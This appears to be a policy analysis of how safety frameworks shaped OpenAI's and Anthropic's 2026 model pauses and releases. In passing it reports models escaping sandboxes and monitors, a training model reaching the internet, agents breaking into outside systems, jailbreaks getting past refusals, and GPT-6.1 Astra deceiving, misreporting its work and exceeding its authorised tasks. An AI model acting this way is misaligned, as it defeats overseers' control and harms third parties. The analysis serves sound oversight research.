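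OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the formal Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a web page, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

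Outside evidence supports the rating. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a simulated company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in all 11 runs that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so the result shows more about what Astra can do inside a network than about whether it can get in.

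OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring every use of Astra with tools outside the company had a "significant compute cost".

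It is harder to establish whether OpenAI would have done all this anyway, because it was already rebuilding its security after the Hugging Face break-in. The best evidence that the framework mattered is that OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra than for its other strong models. The monitoring it required for its stronger models covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. Once it had concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also reserved its strictest security requirements for Astra and for cyber-related work. The framework explains why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, which the break-in alone does not, since Astra had played no part in it.

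The framework had less effect on when development stopped and restarted. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work that fell below its new requirements. On 28 August, four days before the formal rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement, so on a strict reading the duty to halt never applied. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion without waiting for the formal finding, but it also decided when to make that finding.

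The framework also didn't settle how good the safeguards had to be. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol, so about one in twelve got past this safeguard. When testers told the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI's own simulations had found Astra better at staying within its limits. A framework with a numerical limit would have made it easier to say whether such results were acceptable.

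### What drove the pauses of 2026

OpenAI also stopped work that had little to do with the rating of a particular model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in staff access to an unreleased model, and its August posts cover the response to the break-in. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* covers the end of the September pause.

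| When OpenAI paused | What it paused | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New failures that existing tests had missed | Limited access resumed after new tests and monitoring |
| Immediately after the break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | The break-in | OpenAI reviewed each workload before letting it resume |
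| For two weeks after the break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for safer training environments and more evidence of alignment | The run started again |
| After 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |

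OpenAI's July decision to pause did not depend on a capability threshold. The company had already tested the model, and the failures appeared only when staff used it for long tasks. A framework that calls for action when a test gives a certain result couldn't have triggered this pause, because OpenAI didn't yet have a test that would detect these failures.

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons. On 1 September it said it had paused after the break-in to strengthen its training systems. In another post, OpenAI says the pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That commitment has no stated trigger, so almost any pause could count as honouring it. The break-in is the better explanation, because OpenAI had begun restricting its research systems before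 it had its results on Astra.

The cost of these measures is hard to estimate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power used to investigate the break-in. That excludes engineers' time and the value of the delayed training, which was probably much greater.

An incident clearly caused the September pause. A model in training used a flaw in the handling of internet addresses to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was highest-priority, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for such alerts by about two hours.

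OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found new ways to escape, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

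Anthropic's summer pause looks similar. The company disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during those evaluations. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so the break-ins explain the pause better than the policy does.

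Fear of liability may have contributed to the August pauses. A company whose software breaks into another firm's systems can expect a lawsuit, and stronger safeguards help it argue that it acted responsibly. California's subpoena and lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, though OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected legal action. The state served the subpoena in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October according to International Business Times UK, and sued on 16 November.

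In the lawsuit, the Attorney General's office alleges that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Whatever the court decides, OpenAI's framework did not lead the company to secure the test well enough, and the company changed its practice in response to the accident.

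### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

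The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference. But Rai and Mint do not report a Preparedness Framework threshold among the reasons for it. The framework may have mattered indirectly. OpenAI says that a model with Critical hacking abilities needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against misuse, and these are harder to provide if the model ignores the limits of its task.

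OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because businesses don't want an agent that changes files without permission and then misreports what it did. Any seller of agents would have to manage the trade-off Jain described between making the model persistent on hard tasks and keeping it within its authorisation. The 20 September incident, in which a model reached the internet, didn't directly cause the delay because that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had made the whole company more alert to such behaviour.

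The delay to OpenAI's product line was short. By 25 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, less than two months after the earliest date GPT-6.1 could have come out. OpenAI rated both new models Critical in cybersecurity and released them with stricter safeguards that also restrict some legitimate security research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). Security professionals in its Daybreak programme had to keep using earlier models, and OpenAI gave no date for offering them the new ones.

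OpenAI accepted limits on Astra in September and similar limits again in November, which strengthens the case that the framework matters. The September limits alone could have been a reaction to the frightening events of that summer. The second set makes such limits look more like the usual consequence of a Critical rating.

The release of GPT-6.2 also makes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 harder to interpret. OpenAI admitted that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added instructions to its coding product that reduce these omissions and released the models. Poor reporting to the user had been one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The earlier model's faults may have been much worse, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

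The new release was also OpenAI's first outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting this but doubted that its added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. He also quoted OpenAI's finding that the model evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. Like the biological ratings in 2025, the High rating seems to have led OpenAI to add safeguards without stopping the launch.

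### Decisions that companies attribute to a law

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI attributed its pauses to the break-in, its framework and the demands of safe development. The posts do not mention SB 53, the AI Act or any other law. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent came before the relevant duties applied in either Europe or California.

Companies have delayed products in Europe, but the well-known examples mostly concern other laws. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its US launch, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The next month, Meta said it would withhold an upcoming multimodal model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta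 was then in a dispute with privacy regulators over training data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent later in the European Economic Area than elsewhere but did not name a law as the cause.

These delays show that companies change their launches when a regulator can stop a service, though none shows that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk have kept a model from European customers. In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The European Commission has had a comparable power over models with systemic risk only since 2 August 2026, and California has no such power under SB 53.

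An early effect on releases would also be surprising, because if SB 53 works as Ziosi and colleagues intend, it will change what officials know before it changes what companies are allowed to release.

SB 53 could affect a developer's decision without any public sign that it had. For example, if lawyers warned that a release would breach the developer's published framework, the developer might wait until its safeguards were ready. Its announcement would probably credit the safety team and not mention the legal advice, so only someone with access to the company's records could tell that the law had caused the delay.

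### What happened in other industries

Other industries have a longer record with laws that make firms plan for their own risks, which scholars call management-based regulation. The best-known study of their effects is *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) by Lori Bennear, an environmental economist. Fourteen American states had required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and write plans for reducing pollution. Factories usually chose their own goals. Massachusetts, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

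Bennear used yearly records from about 31,000 plants to compare how pollution changed in states with a planning law and in states without one. Emissions were falling everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect. In an invented example, plants under a planning law cut their yearly releases from 100 tonnes to 50, while other plants cut theirs from 100 to 70. The law's estimated effect is the 20-tonne difference, or 29% of the 70 tonnes that would have remained without it.

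She found an effect of about that size, a reduction of roughly 30% in toxic releases, which faded after about six years. One plausible reason is that planning first uncovers cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or eliminating a solvent the plant doesn't need. Once the plant has made those, planning would achieve less unless somebody forced the plant to accept real costs.

The result is encouraging for AI laws because a duty to plan changed what firms did, even with little control over what the plans contained. It probably applies best to cheap measures that a developer had overlooked, such as monitoring test systems that no team was responsible for. It applies less well to holding back a profitable model. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so its interests partly match the public's, but a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival.

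The studies also measure different kinds of harm. Factories release chemicals every year, so Bennear could observe small improvements, though the plants reported their own figures. Catastrophes from AI are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the plans work. If the effect of planning also fades in AI, it could fade just as models become more dangerous.

Firms that estimate their own risks may understate them, as happened in banking. Under international rules adopted in the 2000s, large banks could use internal models to estimate how likely their borrowers were to default, and lower estimates let them hold less capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany and found that banks systematically reported too little risk under this system, especially the banks with more to gain from doing so.

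An AI developer has a similar motive, and its estimates are harder to check. Behn and his colleagues could compare estimates with the number of loans that later went bad, but catastrophic attacks are too rare for such a comparison.

A plan can also satisfy a regulator but be useless in an emergency. BP's legally required response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, written before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there. A framework copied from a competitor could contain similarly irrelevant promises and still meet SB 53's publication requirement. Regular exercises would expose some of these faults, because staff trying to follow the plan would find that it didn't fit their systems.

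### Why causes are hard to separate

Only a few companies train models at the frontier, and each makes a handful of major release decisions a year. Bennear could average over thousands of factories, so an odd decision at one of them hardly affected the result. Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the AI cases, so a change of chief executive or a single accident could alter the overall finding.

There is also no good comparison group. Companies without frameworks release models with fewer protections. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that a model from DeepSeek had produced information about biological weapons without blocking any of the requests. But DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, operates under different laws and publishes its model weights. A company that cares more about safety may be more likely both to write a framework and to restrict its models, even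 if the framework has no effect.

Possible causes of training and release decisions often coincide. Within about a month in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, and Astra produced results that might meet the Critical threshold. Based on dates alone, any of the three could explain the August pause. Comparing models within one company, such as Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 or Astra with Sol, is more informative because most of the outside pressures are the same.

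Companies also choose which reasons to publish. A company that wants to look responsible has a motive to attribute a decision to its framework, while one facing a lawsuit may prefer not to call its earlier safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's different accounts of its two-week pause could all be honest, since a decision can have more than one cause, but they show that a single public explanation is weak evidence of why a company made a decision.

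A framework's effect would be much easier to see if the developer wrote down, before running a test, what it would do after each possible result, including how long it would hold the model back and at what cost. An outside evaluator could keep a dated copy and compare it with what the developer did. For example, Cedar might record in March that it would release on 10 June unless its safeguards missed a stated target. If they missed it and Cedar waited until August, the evaluator would have evidence that the framework delayed the release. The evaluator could also tell if Cedar had lowered the target, because it would still have the original.
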